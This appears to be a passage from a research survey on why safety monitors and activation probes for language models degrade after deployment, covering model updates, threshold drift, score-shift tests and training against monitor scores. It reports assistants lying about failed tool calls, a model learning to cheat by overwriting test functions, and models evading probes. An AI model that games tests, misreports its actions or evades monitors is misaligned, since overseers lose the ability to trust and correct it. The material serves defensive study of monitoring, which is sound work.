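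Most of the unfamiliar failures still went undetected. When an assistant secretly used a tool or lied about a failed tool call, only a few tokens were unusual, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation diluted them. Adding distance in activation space helped less, because activations from the sycophantic conversations lay largely along the same line as the training data and so didn't look unusual.

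The Swahili column shows that nearly every harmless conversation in the new language set off the distance alarm. Adding 20 of these conversations to the data that defined "normal" cut the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering detection. An alarm like this therefore seems better suited to choosing what to audit than to refusing requests. It might also be less useful with a distilled probe, which normally reads a model that hasn't been trained for monitoring. The distance worked better on the activations of the fine-tuned classifier than on those of a model without that training.

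### Disagreement between monitors

Another idea is to train several probes from different random seeds, or on different layers, and audit the cases where they disagree. The table's results for seeds are discouraging. Taking the highest score from five classifiers did slightly worse than using one, and Feng and colleagues found that the five gave highly correlated scores. Probes on different layers may well share mistakes too, because they learn the costly check's systematic errors from the same labels.

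*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, which samples many versions of a classifier's last layer and deliberately searches for ones that strongly disagree with the original on new inputs. Under certain assumptions about the data shift and the true labels, D3M provably detects shifts that make the classifier worse, and it aims to ignore harmless ones. A last layer is about as small as a probe, so adapting the method would take little compute, but the work concerns machine-learning classifiers in general, not monitors of language models.

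A second monitor built on a different model offers more independence. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, took 49 harmful inputs that an automated search had altered until one text classifier scored them as safe. Comparing the classifier's scores with those of Llama Guard, a separate safety model, exposed 37 of the 49, and the best of the alternatives exposed 46. When both models judged the content harmful, disagreement flagged only 1 case in 50. The comparison adds nothing when the two monitors agree, even if both are wrong. Running a second model also gives up much of the saving from distillation, unless the developer runs it only on a sample.

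### Shifts in the scores

A developer can also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the monitor's recent scores as a group with a stored set from when it was known to work. The test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of scores below any single cut-off. If 90% of the stored scores are below 0.3 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the largest gap is at least 30 percentage points.

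Leong ran this test on streams of scores from four text classifiers and introduced five kinds of change partway through. Using a window of the latest 100 or 200 scores, the test raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change in 86.8% of trials. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 inputs after the change on average. But on mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless the alarm was recalibrated on representative traffic.

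The detection rate makes the method look better than it is, because the changed streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts while the stored scores came from harmless ones, which made the difference easy to detect. Leong notes that the trials measure whether the test detects a change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. If a new kind of failure makes up 1% of traffic, it can widen the gap by at most about 0.01, while chance alone produces a gap of about 0.12 between two samples of 100. The test therefore cannot detect rare misses. It also cannot detect a common failure whose scores resemble those of ordinary traffic.

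None of these alarms is reliable against deliberate evasion, because an attacker can search for inputs that score low on the monitor and also don't trigger the alarms.

### After a model update

Updates to the monitored model are the most predictable cause of decay. Duan found that fine-tuning often lowers a frozen probe's AUROC, and that the effect depends heavily on what the probe detects. Across all the updates tested, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss. The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different direction from the one the old probe measured.

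AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it can also stay high while the monitor stops working as intended. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then kept the probes and thresholds fixed and replaced the model with a later public version. In 10 of their 18 main tests the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. No AUROC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under the criteria in Duan's study.

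| Update | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | Rose about 15-fold | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Roughly doubled | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, one post-training step | Almost unchanged | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

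In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations flags about 15%. Harmful scores rise as well, so the ranking hardly changes. Users would soon complain about the extra false alarms. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because detection halved while the monitor raised fewer flags, which could look like an improvement.

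Eight of the ten increases occurred in the first half of the tests, where most of the updates turned a base model into an assistant. Updates between later versions, which a live service is more likely to make, shifted the rate by this much in three of nine tests. The two halves also used different prompts and formats, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

Shire and Kim tested a check that needs no new labels. The developer runs the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the updated model, then uses the average and spread of their scores to estimate how many harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled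 or halved. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged more of these cases than the check did, but cleared only 54% of the others because it is sensitive to any change in the scores.

Resetting the threshold so that it again flags 1% of the stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This works only if the stored prompts still resemble live traffic. It also doesn't show whether the monitor still catches harmful prompts, so the developer should keep some labelled harmful prompts too and rerun the monitor on them.

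Duan found that realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired every stale probe, where a repair meant restoring enough of the AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests, however, one common way of realigning preserved the AUROC but left the false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, so a developer who realigns a probe still has to reset its threshold.

### New uses

A monitor can also become less accurate even if the model stays the same, because people start using the service differently. The probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed most attacks in very long ones. Moving a monitor from chat to agents can also change what its score means. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* applied a probe for reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the intended task) to agents in simulated household and shopping tasks. A high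 probe score did not necessarily mean that the agent was about to cheat. Adding the agent's uncertainty about its next tokens and the context of the decision gave better predictions than the probe alone.

Monitors can withstand some shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied probes that detect when a model mixes up which details in its prompt belong together. The researchers froze the probes, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material. Across six models, the probes kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the model's own confidence. These were controlled changes to one task, though, and a new group of users may change many things at once.

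Some probe designs transfer to new data or models better than others. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes anchored probes, which represent each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts. These similarities can keep their meaning when the raw activation values change. When transferred between two sets of mathematics problems on the same model, an anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for a standard probe. When the model changed as well, anchored probes averaged 0.705 after calibration. Transfer between two collections of harmful conversations was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.796 in one direction and 0.651 in the other.

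Audits of a new use can also supply training data, and even a few dozen labelled examples were enough to improve the high-stakes probes.

### Training the model on the monitor's score

If a developer rewards a model for low monitor scores, training can lower the scores without fixing the behaviour. The model can learn to write text that the probe scores incorrectly, or its weights can change so that the same text produces different activations.

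Researchers built a benchmark for this kind of training using Qwen3 4B, which can cheat on programming problems by overwriting the function that tests its code. Without a monitor, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems. The researchers then added a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out examples. None of the three final models cheated when training penalised the answers that the probe flagged, but one of three learned to cheat when training only discarded those answers. In the runs that ended in cheating, across several kinds of monitor, the monitors' accuracy at detecting it fell by about 16 points over the course of training. Some changes in the answers, such as extra comments that misdescribed the code, looked like evasion, but there were too few runs to be sure.

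A monitor does not have to decay for this to go wrong. In one run, the monitor caught 90% of cheating answers. A cheating answer that slipped through earned 3.5 points, while one that the monitor caught earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure. The average reward for cheating was therefore:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Cheating earned a higher average reward than failing honestly, and the model learned to cheat. Increasing the penalty by one point would have lowered that average to −0.1, but would also have punished wrongly flagged honest answers more severely.

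When Prasad and colleagues used probes as rewards, they scored the answers by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy's activations depend only on the text, so the model being trained can't fool the probe by changing its own activations. It can still learn to write text that fools the probe. This method also requires storing a second model and running an extra pass over every answer.

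Prasad and colleagues found that they could stop using the copy of the original model after training. When they used the reward probe to choose the best of several corrections or retractions, it was as accurate on the trained model's activations as on the original's. But their training never rewarded the model for changing those activations. A developer who had trained against the activations of the model being updated could not expect the probe to stay as accurate, and would need new labels from the costly check to find out.

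### Testing monitors before they are needed

In its December 2026 primer, AISI says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. In the companion report, Taylor and colleagues draw on AISI's pre-release tests of leading models and report that many of the properties that make those models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

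Real examples of the harm seldom exist before release, so developers test monitors on synthetic ones, and the results depend on how they generate them. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a language-model monitor of AI agents missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending only on the method that generated them. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic examples represent the harm that would occur in use. An audit sample avoids that problem because its cases come from real traffic, but it can't measure how a monitor would handle a harm that hasn't happened yet.
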